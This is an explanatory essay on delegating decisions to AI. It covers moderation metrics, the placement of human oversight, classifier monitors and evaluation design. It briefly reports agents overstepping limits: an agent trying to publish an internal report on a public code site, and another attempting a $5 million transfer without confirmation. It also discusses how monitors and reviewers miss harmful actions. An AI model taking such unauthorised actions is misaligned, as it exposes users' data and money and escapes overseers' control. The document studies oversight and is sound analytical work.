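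A system can miss half of all violations and still have almost perfect accuracy because violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall has an accuracy of about 99.95%, while a system that never removes anything has an accuracy of 99.9%.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means that its software catches fewer than two in every 1,000 violations by users. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that such figures mean the same thing on every platform. The recall of automated systems also excludes what reviewers catch later. In the million-post example, the software removes 47.5% of violating posts on its own, and reviewers raise the total to 77.5%.

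Meta also publishes a global precision figure, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers late 2025, presented the same kind of data in a more flattering way, by reporting that Meta had incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter.

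Both descriptions fit the company in the example. It is right about 7,750 of its 8,500 removals, a precision of 91%. It wrongly removes 750 posts out of a million, or 0.075%. Neither percentage would change if the software left up 20,000 rule-breaking posts instead of 2,000, as long as the total number of posts and the removals stayed the same.

*Prevalence* comes closer to measuring the effect of leaving posts up. Meta uses samples to estimate the share of viewed content that breaks a given rule. For adult nudity on Facebook, it was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence cannot show whether software or a reviewer let a post through, and it depends on how people label the samples. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity seemed to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

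### Did people decide when they set the threshold?

Platforms can argue that software doesn't really decide anything, because people wrote the rules and chose the thresholds in advance. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) calls the company's expert teams "the architects of Meta's AI enforcement", who set the policies, train the models and check the results.

There is a lot of truth in this. A threshold expresses a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that a platform can only remove a post or leave it up, that it removes posts scoring above 0.95, and that a score of 0.95 really does mean a 95% chance that the post breaks the rules. At the threshold, the expected harm of the two options should be equal:

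**0.95 × harm of leaving up a violation = 0.05 × harm of removing a harmless post**

The platform therefore treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a violation left up. If it lowered the threshold to 0.8, the ratio would be four to one. People make this judgement about safety and free expression, and it affects far more posts than any reviewer could. In January 2025, for example, Meta announced steps to allow more speech. By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

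The person who sets the removal threshold at 0.95 decides how cautious the software should be, but has not read the posts and does not know which of them will score 0.96. The software decides which posts to remove. Results can also change without a change in policy. A bug at Meta in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events.

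The better people could predict the outcome in a particular case, the more of the decision they made in advance. With matching, a person may have looked at an image and judged it to be terrorist propaganda, so removing an exact copy mostly carries out that person's decision. A bank manager who writes an if-then rule about income has not seen the applicants, but can work out how the rule will affect any of them. Someone who sets the threshold for a predictive classifier can at best estimate the overall numbers of removals and mistakes.

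For predictive systems, setting the threshold and removing an individual post are separate decisions, and a good description names both. A regulator who thinks a platform removes too much should question the people who set the threshold. A user whose joke was removed needs someone to look at the joke itself, even if an expert approved the threshold.

### Language models join the reviewers

The newest systems change who or what decides the outcome after software flags a post. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta wants these tools to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and moderation in areas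 like drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

In the example, this would mean giving part of the queue of 20,000 posts to a language model. Suppose the model decides 15,000 of them and removes the same proportion as the reviewers did. The automated share of removals then rises from 59% to 90%, but the share of all posts decided by software rises only from 98% to 99.5%. Removal statistics leave out the posts that stay up, but they track the replacement of reviewers much better than the share of all posts does.

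Meta says it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system has consistently outperformed its current methods. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These results are promising, but Meta chose which ones to publish and did not give the original error rate. The examples are also mainly scams, impersonation and solicitation, where people can usually agree on the right answer, so they are weak evidence about political speech like the councillor's video, which divided even the Oversight Board.

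In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the potential benefits of Meta's new AI systems, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. Meta says these systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. But the co-chairs were concerned about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms and what cannot". They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, while Meta says its new systems can adapt to slang and regional code words. The co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results from different cultures and conflict zones, which could help settle the disagreement.

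Meta has since reported that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell by about 0.03 percentage points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and it credits language models that it deployed "to close enforcement gaps". Prevalence is more relevant than a count of removals because it measures what people still see. However, Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the new method. If similar models both enforce the rules and measure prevalence, they may also miss the same posts.

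### Who rules on appeals?

Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against account closures. It says users can still appeal decisions about individual posts, but does not promise that a person will rule on those appeals. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on such complaints and bars platforms from making them by automated means alone. The Scottish councillor's appeal was outside the EU, and no person reviewed it.

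Platforms publish some data on reversals, but these are hard to interpret as error rates. Meta's count of restored posts includes both successful appeals and mistakes that Meta found itself. The people who appeal are also not typical of everyone whose posts are removed. Suppose that, in the example, users appeal 40% of the software's wrong removals and 10% of its correct ones. That makes 100 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. If reviewers judge them all correctly, they reverse 17% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of the software's removals were wrong.

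Appeals reveal even less about posts that stay up. The author has no reason to complain, and other people can usually appeal only if they have seen the post and reported it. If a scam reaches only people who believe it, it may go unreported until someone has lost money.

The Oversight Board may soon be able to provide better evidence. In October 2026, it announced new research in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system for this research, and has asked for public comments on how such systems should route posts to human reviewers, handle appeals and be tested. A figure for how often the new system passes posts to a person would be especially useful, since neither the EU's database nor Meta's regular enforcement figures include one.

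## Where should human oversight be placed?

Meta cannot have people read every post, and Doctronic does not plan to have doctors check every prescription renewal indefinitely. Both companies have to choose which AI decisions people check, and whether people check them before or after they take effect.

Besides approval gates, vetoes and advance limits, they can use a *later audit*, in which people examine decisions that have already taken effect.

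| Form of oversight | What people can still change | How fast they must act | How many cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The decision in front of them | No deadline, but the case waits | As many as they have time to read |
| Veto | The decision, until it takes effect | Sometimes within seconds | All in principle, but in practice only those that somebody notices |
| Later audit | Future decisions, and any damage they can still repair | Within days or weeks | Usually a sample |
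| Advance limits | Which decisions the machine can make at all | Before the machine runs | Every case, if somebody foresaw the problem |

Baum and Laux point out that people who set limits face a different question from reviewers and auditors. They have to judge whether the range of decisions open to the machine is narrow enough, whereas a reviewer judges whether a particular decision is acceptable. Baum and Laux count limits as oversight only if people can revise them after observing how the machine behaves. Limits therefore depend on audits to show what needs revising.

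### Matching the oversight to the decision

An approval gate suits irreversible decisions if they are rare enough for people to review each one properly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It describes continuous oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale.

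Requiring human approval before a decision takes effect protects people only if waiting does them little harm. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid under a strict limit set in advance. The model may build a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". If staff have time for only half the queue, though, the families at the bottom get no aid even though nobody refused them, and the model's ranking has determined which families those are. The limit works only if staff review the whole queue, or if families they never reach get aid by default.

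People who must approve each decision tire quickly when decisions are frequent. If the decisions are easy to reverse, setting limits in advance and auditing afterward is usually enough. A spam filter can move thousands of messages a day because recipients can retrieve any that were wrongly filtered. Frequent decisions that nobody can reverse are much harder to oversee, and it may be best to change the decision itself. An agent that deletes files could instead move them to a folder that empties after 30 days, which would give people a month to veto a deletion. This uses some storage and works poorly for files that someone wanted deleted for privacy reasons.

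People can oversee very fast decisions, such as a car's emergency braking, only by setting limits in advance and auditing the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who supervise from a distance learn of harm to individuals late.

Decisions that are hard to check are a problem for every form of oversight, especially gates. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. A gate staffed by these people would have produced a record of careful checking and still let defects through.

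A later audit sometimes has an advantage because the right answer has emerged by then. A cancer that screening missed may show up as an interval cancer within two years, even though re-examining the original scan would not have revealed it. But a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. When the right answer never emerges, an organisation can have a second person assess a sample from scratch, or it can stop the machine from making that decision.

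### One reviewer and a thousand decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which ten do harm. Eight of those ten are among 50 decisions that nobody can reverse. One reviewer has time to check 100 decisions.

If the reviewer picks 100 at random, they will include one harmful decision on average. If the reviewer instead reads all 50 irreversible decisions and 50 of the other 950, they will include about eight (8 + 2 × 50/950, or 8.1). But the reviewer still has to recognise the harm. The software testers at Claude Code's approval gate caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that detection rate the results look much worse:

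| What the reviewer reads | Harmful decisions caught with perfect detection | Harmful decisions caught at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| All 50 irreversible ones and 50 others | 8.1 | 1.1 |

A perfect reviewer who is badly placed catches about as much as a poor reviewer who is well placed, so the organisation needs both good placement and good review to stop most of the harm.

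The 50 other decisions take up half the reviewer's day and contain only 0.1 harmful decisions on average. If the reviewer skipped them and spent twice as long on each irreversible decision, the detection rate would have to rise only from 13.6% to 13.8% to catch as many harmful decisions as before. Harm is also more common among the irreversible decisions, at 16% instead of 1%, which may make it easier to spot.

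Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem of poor detection. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of a machine's outputs that people must review to reach a target accuracy:

**Share to review = (target accuracy − machine's accuracy) ÷ (machine's error rate × detection rate)**

If only harmful decisions count as errors, the machine in the example is right 99% of the time. Halving the harm means raising this to 99.5%. A perfect reviewer would have to read half of all decisions (0.005 ÷ 0.01). A reviewer with a detection rate of 13.6% would have to read 368% of them, so the target cannot be met even if people read everything.

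The formula holds only if errors are as common among the reviewed outputs as among the rest. It also counts every error equally, although an organisation can repair some of them later. Choosing which outputs to review can therefore remove more harm than the formula predicts. A perfect reviewer who read only the 50 irreversible decisions, 5% of the total, would remove 80% of the harm.

Placement helps this much only because the harm in the example is concentrated. If the ten harmful decisions were spread evenly, the reviewer would reach one of them regardless of placement. Reviewing the irreversible decisions would still make sense, but it would not catch more harmful decisions overall.

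Real systems seem to differ in how easily people can direct review to their likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other only 29.6%, possibly because its mistakes were easier to pick out in advance.

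An organisation that does not know where its AI systems make errors can use the results of earlier human checks to decide which tasks most need the remaining ones. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm for doing this. The paper tests it on synthetic data and one survey, which differ considerably from the conditions in a working hospital or bank.

Reviewers can also divide their attention within a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and a statistical rule chose which ones most needed a human judgement. Their predictions of a paper's average review score were about as accurate with human judgements on just three aspects (claims and evidence, originality, and significance) as with human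 judgements on all ten.

This was a reconstruction from up to 3,408 old conference submissions. A language model extracted the "human judgements" from existing reviews, which also contained the scores the researchers were trying to predict. Tan and colleagues therefore think their results are probably optimistic, and they make no claim about hours saved.

Tan and colleagues' rule never selected ethics for human review. Fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed ethics, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. But a rare ethical problem may be what a human reviewer should catch. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose in advance some aspects that humans always judge. Adding ethics to the aspects reviewed by humans made almost no difference to accuracy.

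### Checking the unseen cases

After the reviewer has read 100 decisions, no person has looked at the other 900. About two of those are harmful, but a real organisation would not know that. It chose which decisions to review based on a belief about where the harm is, and it cannot tell from the reviewed cases whether that belief is right.

Having a system flag its low-confidence cases for human review finds some errors with little effort, but misses those it makes with high confidence. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (Fox Rothschild, 2025) summarises a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, that most systems cannot accurately detect their own limits and may not hand over control when they should. Tan and colleagues add that a machine's errors tend to repeat across cases, whereas people's errors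 are more idiosyncratic. One flaw in a system can therefore affect many cases that no person sees. They recommend that people fully review a random fraction of cases.

Random sampling takes a long time to show how often rare harm occurs. If an auditor examines 20 of the 900 unseen decisions each working day, a month's sample of 400 would contain less than one harmful decision on average. Even if the auditor found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or nearly seven harmful decisions a day. After a year, the auditor would have examined 5,000 decisions and should have found ten or eleven harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But sampling would reveal a serious breakdown much sooner. If the rate jumped to 5%, each day's 20 cases would contain one harmful decision on average.

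These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful decision, so examining a few cases thoroughly is better than skimming many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related test of the reviewers. People re-examine past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, and the organisation compares their findings with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

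Even in cases that people review, the finished output can make the machine look more accurate than it is. Azevedo calls this problem *masking*. If a machine is right two thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work will be right. Managers who look only at the finished work may conclude that the machine no longer needs reviewers, even though their corrections raised the accuracy. To avoid this, managers can record the machine's answers before anyone corrects them. Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

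### Evidence from outside the machine

Wherever an organisation places its reviewers, they need some information that does not come from the AI system they are checking. For example, if an agent describes a command as a small clean-up, reviewers should get the number of records the command would delete directly from the database.

Better explanations from an AI system do not replace well-placed human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes tests of an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, so measuring only speed and confidence would have overstated its benefit.

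People can also lose their independence gradually. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician may have absorbed from the system a sense of what a dangerous case looks like, and will apply it even when overruling a particular alert. Seeing the patient directly does not fully solve this, because that sense now partly shapes how the clinician interprets the patient. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people to make themselves, which maintains their skills. This would also give the organisation some human judgements to compare with the machine's.

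### One person in two roles

A loan officer who must approve every loan is part of the process that produces loans. If the bank also relies on the officer to notice when its software starts to fail, the two jobs can conflict, because the officer is supposed to keep applications moving but may need to stop them all and admit that last month's approvals were mistakes.

For Baum and Laux, whether the decision-maker should also be the overseer is a design problem. One person can hold both roles, and someone who makes the decisions every day will know the work well. But someone that involved can lose the critical distance an overseer needs, and the involvement also brings conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias.

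People may also slip from one role into the other without noticing. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Each group received 82 AI-graded answers and had 20 minutes to check the system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants started by regrading every answer, then found they could not finish. One said the layout had made them revert to "old habits".

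When the participants designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. Overseers would then no longer have to approve every answer and would instead have something closer to a veto. Faas and colleagues turned the participants' ideas into twelve design considerations, including varied work, feedback and contact with other overseers. They did not measure how many grading errors people found, so the considerations may make oversight more satisfying without making it more effective.

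Baum and Laux offer two remedies for the conflict between roles. The organisation can assign a second, independent person to look for patterns across many decisions. If that is impractical, the software can show the decider where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, develop the first remedy into three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects errors in individual reports, a system designer watches for declining performance across many scans, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining when necessary. However, when they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that separating the roles could make responsibility unclear, because each of two official overseers might leave a problem to the other.

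### How much of this has anyone tested?

The recent frameworks agree on many points. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches for low-risk processing. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones to people. IMDA wants organisations to audit their human oversight regularly.

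This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the researchers overlap. Baum and Laux both co-wrote the framework by Gaube and colleagues, and two of its other co-authors, Langer and Feit, also worked on the grading workshops. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider shortage of evidence, since most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

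Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is the right standard. Applying their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis helped them identify unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm in any of them. IMDA revised its framework with feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies from several of them. This is good evidence that companies can follow the advice, but it doesn't establish that the advice works.

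IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, but an override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. Reid and colleagues recommend a better set of measures. They include both of IMDA's but also plant errors, which shows what share people detect.

Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This is probably the most useful rule in any of the frameworks, because organisations otherwise tend to spend less time on each case when the system speeds up. It would also be expensive to follow, and the report, which is based on existing research and consultation with industry, does not include a trial of it.

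### Should a machine do the checking?

If people detect only 13.6% of the harm, an organisation could have another machine do the check. The classifier that replaced the user's approval in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in an earlier test it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At those rates, it would check all 1,000 decisions in the example, stop about nine of the ten harmful ones and wrongly block four others. The reviewer would then have about 13 blocked decisions to examine each day and plenty of time for the irreversible ones.

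These rates come from separate tests on coding work, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for loans or prescriptions. But the classifier has stopped real mistakes. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. The classifier also gets some information from outside the agent, such as the current state of the project's files, which it checks before a command that could discard unsaved work.

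This delegates one more decision, which somebody then has to oversee. If a third machine does that job, somebody has to oversee that machine too. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates. In that case, the second check would add less protection than its test results suggest.

Supporters of automation can reply that people who approve 86% of dangerous commands exercise little control, so replacing them gives up little. This is persuasive for coding commands, where what matters is whether the database survives, but less so for a family refused aid, who may want someone to hear their reasons and be able to change the answer. *AllotNet* reserves the final decision for "a human being" whom people can ask why, which a classifier with a better detection rate would not provide.

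An automated check can still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic designed its auto mode classifier never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such limits cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. To find others, people also need to review a sample of the actions the classifier allows, since they would otherwise not see them.

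## How should a delegated decision be evaluated?

Suppose that a hospital has 10,000 scans to assess and that 60 of them show cancer. A classifier flags 1,000 scans, which include 54 of the cancers, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also correctly leaves 8,994 healthy scans unflagged, which brings its accuracy to 90.5%. Two radiologists read each flagged scan, but the hospital still has to decide what to do with the other 9,000, six of which show cancer:

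| What happens to the 9,000 unflagged scans | Cancers missed among them | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, who finds 75% of cancers, reads each scan | 1.5 on average | 9,000 |
| Nobody reads them | 6 | 0 |

The loss is four times as large in the second arrangement, although the classifier is the same and its accuracy is still 90.5%. Accuracy is a property of the classifier, and anyone with labelled scans can measure it. The harm depends on what the hospital lets the classifier decide. In the first arrangement, the classifier decides whether a scan gets one reader or two, and in the second, it decides whether a scan gets any reader.

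The second arrangement may still be the right choice. The extra 9,000 readings find 4.5 cancers, or one for every 2,000 readings, and a hospital that is short of radiologists might save more lives by having them do other work. The classifier's accuracy does not help the hospital choose between the two arrangements.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because it assumes that the radiologist finds 75% of the six cancers that the classifier missed. Those cancers may be unusually faint, and if the radiologist finds only a third of them, four go undetected. A radiologist who knows that the software has marked a scan as clear may also look less closely. Testing the classifier and the radiologist separately would not reveal either problem.

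### The framing trap

Inferring how a whole process behaves from tests of one part is a mistake that Selbst and colleagues named the *framing trap*. Brännström and colleagues, who assessed the municipality's recruitment tool, give the example of a fairness statistic calculated from a model's scores. It says little about whether the model's inputs indirectly reveal someone's background, or whether people use the scores in a way that discriminates. To avoid the trap, they ask four questions about a component:

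1. Where is it in the whole process?
2. How do its outputs affect what happens afterwards?
3. How does it get its inputs?
4. Where do those inputs originally come from, and how do they relate to the wider population?

The second question had a different answer for each of the three ways of integrating the recruitment tool, although the tool never changed. The third question revealed a less obvious problem, which is that candidates' written answers can indicate their background even when the text is anonymous and doesn't mention it. Candidates write the answers that the scoring models receive in a chat interview with the tool, and someone interviewed in a second language may express the same experience less well. A language setting partly dealt with this. The fourth question was the hardest to answer because candidates came through public job adverts and an outside recruitment platform, and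 the pipeline diagram included neither.

### Six steps

The four questions locate a component but do not establish whether it should have the decision. An evaluation that does so could proceed as follows:

1. Name the decision and its alternatives.
2. Weigh each kind of error.
3. Test on the cases that the decision will meet.
4. Include the cases that nobody reviews.
5. Compare the results with the process being replaced.
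6. Repeat the evaluation after anything important changes.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak et al., 2026) provides a good example of the first step. US organisations that recover kidneys from deceased donors must offer them to patients in a fixed order. In 2023, nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted, and many of those probably deteriorated while offers went down the list. An organisation can offer a kidney out of order, which may save it but bypasses the patients next in line.

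Their models predict whether someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, but the decision is whether to keep the kidney in the normal order, offer it out of order or pass the case to someone else. Listing these options shows that the two errors that matter are leaving a kidney in the queue until it is unusable and bypassing patients for no reason. *AI as an intervention* similarly recommends that developers of medical AI work backwards from the patient outcome they want.

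### From error costs to a threshold

The second step determines how sure the machine should be before it acts. A platform's removal threshold implies how much worse one error is than the other, and an evaluator can apply the same reasoning in reverse, starting from the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive, for example that a scan shows cancer. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (acting when there is nothing wrong) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to act when there is). Acting is better when its expected cost, (1 − *p*) × C_FP, is below that of not acting, *p* × C_FN, which works out as:

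**Act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for further tests, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If the tests are more dangerous and a missed cancer is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/10, or 10%.

Suppose the hospital recalled everyone whose scan the classifier flagged. Only 5.4% of them have cancer, which is above the first threshold and below the second. If an unnecessary recall counts as one unit of harm, the policy causes 946 units for every 1,000 people recalled. It prevents 2,646 units if a missed cancer counts as 49 units, but only 486 if a missed cancer counts as nine, in which case the hospital would do better to recall nobody. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends this kind of comparison, in which a classifier should do better than both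 treating everyone and treating no one.

Pollack and colleagues treat leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as offering an easy one out of order. The formula then gives a threshold of one third, so a kidney is offered out of order even if it has a 60% chance of being accepted early. The two-to-one ratio put into the formula is a judgement about fairness, and the patients who lose their turn might choose a different ratio. People who disagree about how bad each error is can at least compare the results at several thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the consequences per 1,000 heart patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%.

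Accuracy counts every error equally, so using it to evaluate decisions assumes that all errors are equally harmful. According to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, this amounts to setting the threshold at 50%. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at the machine learning and fairness conferences.

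The formula works only if the classifier's scores are real probabilities and each decision is independent of the others. If a hospital has only 1,000 appointments for second readings, for example, that limit sets the cut-off, and the hospital does best by giving the appointments to the riskiest scans.

### Which cases to test on

Developers often test medical software on sets with a much higher proportion of sick patients than a hospital would normally see. A classifier's scores might be correct probabilities for a test set in which half the scans show cancer, but in the example only 60 scans in 10,000 do. If the scans are otherwise similar, a score of 70% would then mean a cancer probability of only about 1.4%, below the 2% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a way to correct scores for such differences.

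The kidney study shows a harder version of this problem. Pollack and colleagues left out donors whose kidneys had been offered out of order, so that their data would reflect the normal process. That is sensible for predicting what happens in that process, but the excluded kidneys were presumably among the hardest to place, and the decision mainly concerns those kidneys.

A classifier can look perfect when nobody reviews the cases it doesn't flag. If no radiologist reads the 9,000 unflagged scans, the hospital will at first know only about the cancers found among the flagged ones. The classifier's sensitivity will seem to be 100% until the six cancers it missed appear as interval cancers. Random samples of the unflagged scans would rarely include such infrequent cases, so it is better to test the classifier while radiologists still read every scan.

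Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It also affects bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have committed a crime if released.

### Compared with what?

An evaluation that treats human answers as correct will count some human errors as the AI's. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted quality measures from patients' records. When the two disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time.

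An evaluation should compare the person alone, the person with the machine and, if it is an option, the machine alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all three for bail decisions in Dane County. Showing the judge the tool's recommendation did not significantly improve decisions. The tool alone did worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. The tool might be harmless as advice, but it would have been a mistake to delegate the decision to it.

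An evaluation can also become outdated even when the model has not changed. Suppose an alert flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Doctors respond to the alerts, and only 20 deteriorate. The alert's precision seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%, and a manager who monitored only that figure might switch the alert off, even though it helped protect 20 patients. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that such effects can be mistaken for a real decline in the model during monitoring. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to repeat the comparison with patients who did not get the alert.

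### What each kind of study can establish

| Design | What the researchers do | What they can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Run the program on past cases | How well its output matches the recorded outcomes | How it copes with live data, and how people respond to it |
| Silent running | Run it on live cases but hide the output from staff | Whether it works on current local cases, and how many alerts it would produce | Whether using it would change any outcome |
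| Randomised trial of the whole pipeline | Assign cases by chance to the old process or the new one | Whether the new process is better overall | Which part of it made the difference |
| Randomised trial of one decision | Vary one decision by chance and keep everything else the same | What that decision contributes | Whether it would contribute the same in another pipeline |

The kidney study is an offline test. Its system gives a recommendation only if the uncertainty in its estimate could not change the best choice, which was true of 93.5% of the test kidneys. Pollack and colleagues project that organisations could have flagged up to 43.9% of discarded kidneys for faster placement. But nobody offered those kidneys to other patients, so it is unknown how many would have been accepted. The system passed the remaining 6.5% of cases to a more complex model that stood in for human reviewers,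 so the study did not test the human part of the pipeline either.

Silent running can reveal practical faults that an offline test misses. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* mentions data that arrive too late and too many alerts to handle. Silent running would suit the hospital in the example, because its radiologists would still read all 10,000 scans and could find most of the cancers the classifier left unflagged. It would not show how closely one radiologist reads a scan the software has already passed. Researchers run and report silent trials in very different ways, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

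The MASAI trial randomised a whole screening pipeline, while the Dane County trial varied only whether the judge saw the recommendation.

That design also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 arrested people are randomly assigned to a judge who sees the tool's recommendations and 1,000 to a judge who does not. With the tool, the judge releases 600 people without cash bail, of whom 60 commit a crime. Without it, the judge releases 650, of whom 70 do. We can estimate from this that the tool led the judge to demand bail from about ten more people who would have offended and about 40 more who would not, without knowing which people those were. Using the tool is worthwhile only if releasing someone who offends is more than four times as bad as demanding bail from someone who would not have.

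This reasoning works only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour through the judge's decision alone. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants about their risk scores and this changed what they did.

When a randomised trial isn't possible, the system's decision threshold sometimes provides a substitute. If a hospital phones every patient whose risk score is above 0.70, patients who score 0.71 and 0.69 are probably much alike, but only the first get a call. A difference in their health afterwards can be attributed to the call. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity*. It estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, so it can help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but not whether to abolish the calls.

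### What agent benchmarks score

A benchmark for AI agents is usually an offline test of whether the agent completes a task. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what they score: an answer, a finished product such as a report, the final state of the agent's environment, or the whole workflow. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, checks the final state of a computer system, not the commands that produced it. This allows agents to reach the same goal in different ways, but the check must be able to detect changes that the agent should not have made.

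A bad decision can have a harmless outcome. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that tried to transfer $5 million without asking anyone to confirm. The transfer failed only because the account held too little money. A benchmark that measured only the final balance would have recorded no harm.

A lucky guess can also hide a bad decision on ordinary tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement normally scores the same as one that asks. They removed essential information from 300 programming and database tasks, then gave agents a way to ask for it. With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to notice the gaps and ask, the best solved about 39% and the worst about 5%. The tasks were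 almost impossible to solve without asking, so these figures do not indicate how often an agent would fail in normal work.

The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5% on the benchmark's main measure. That measure gives missed gaps and unnecessary questions a fixed relative weight, regardless of whether a wrong guess would misname a column or delete a customer's records.

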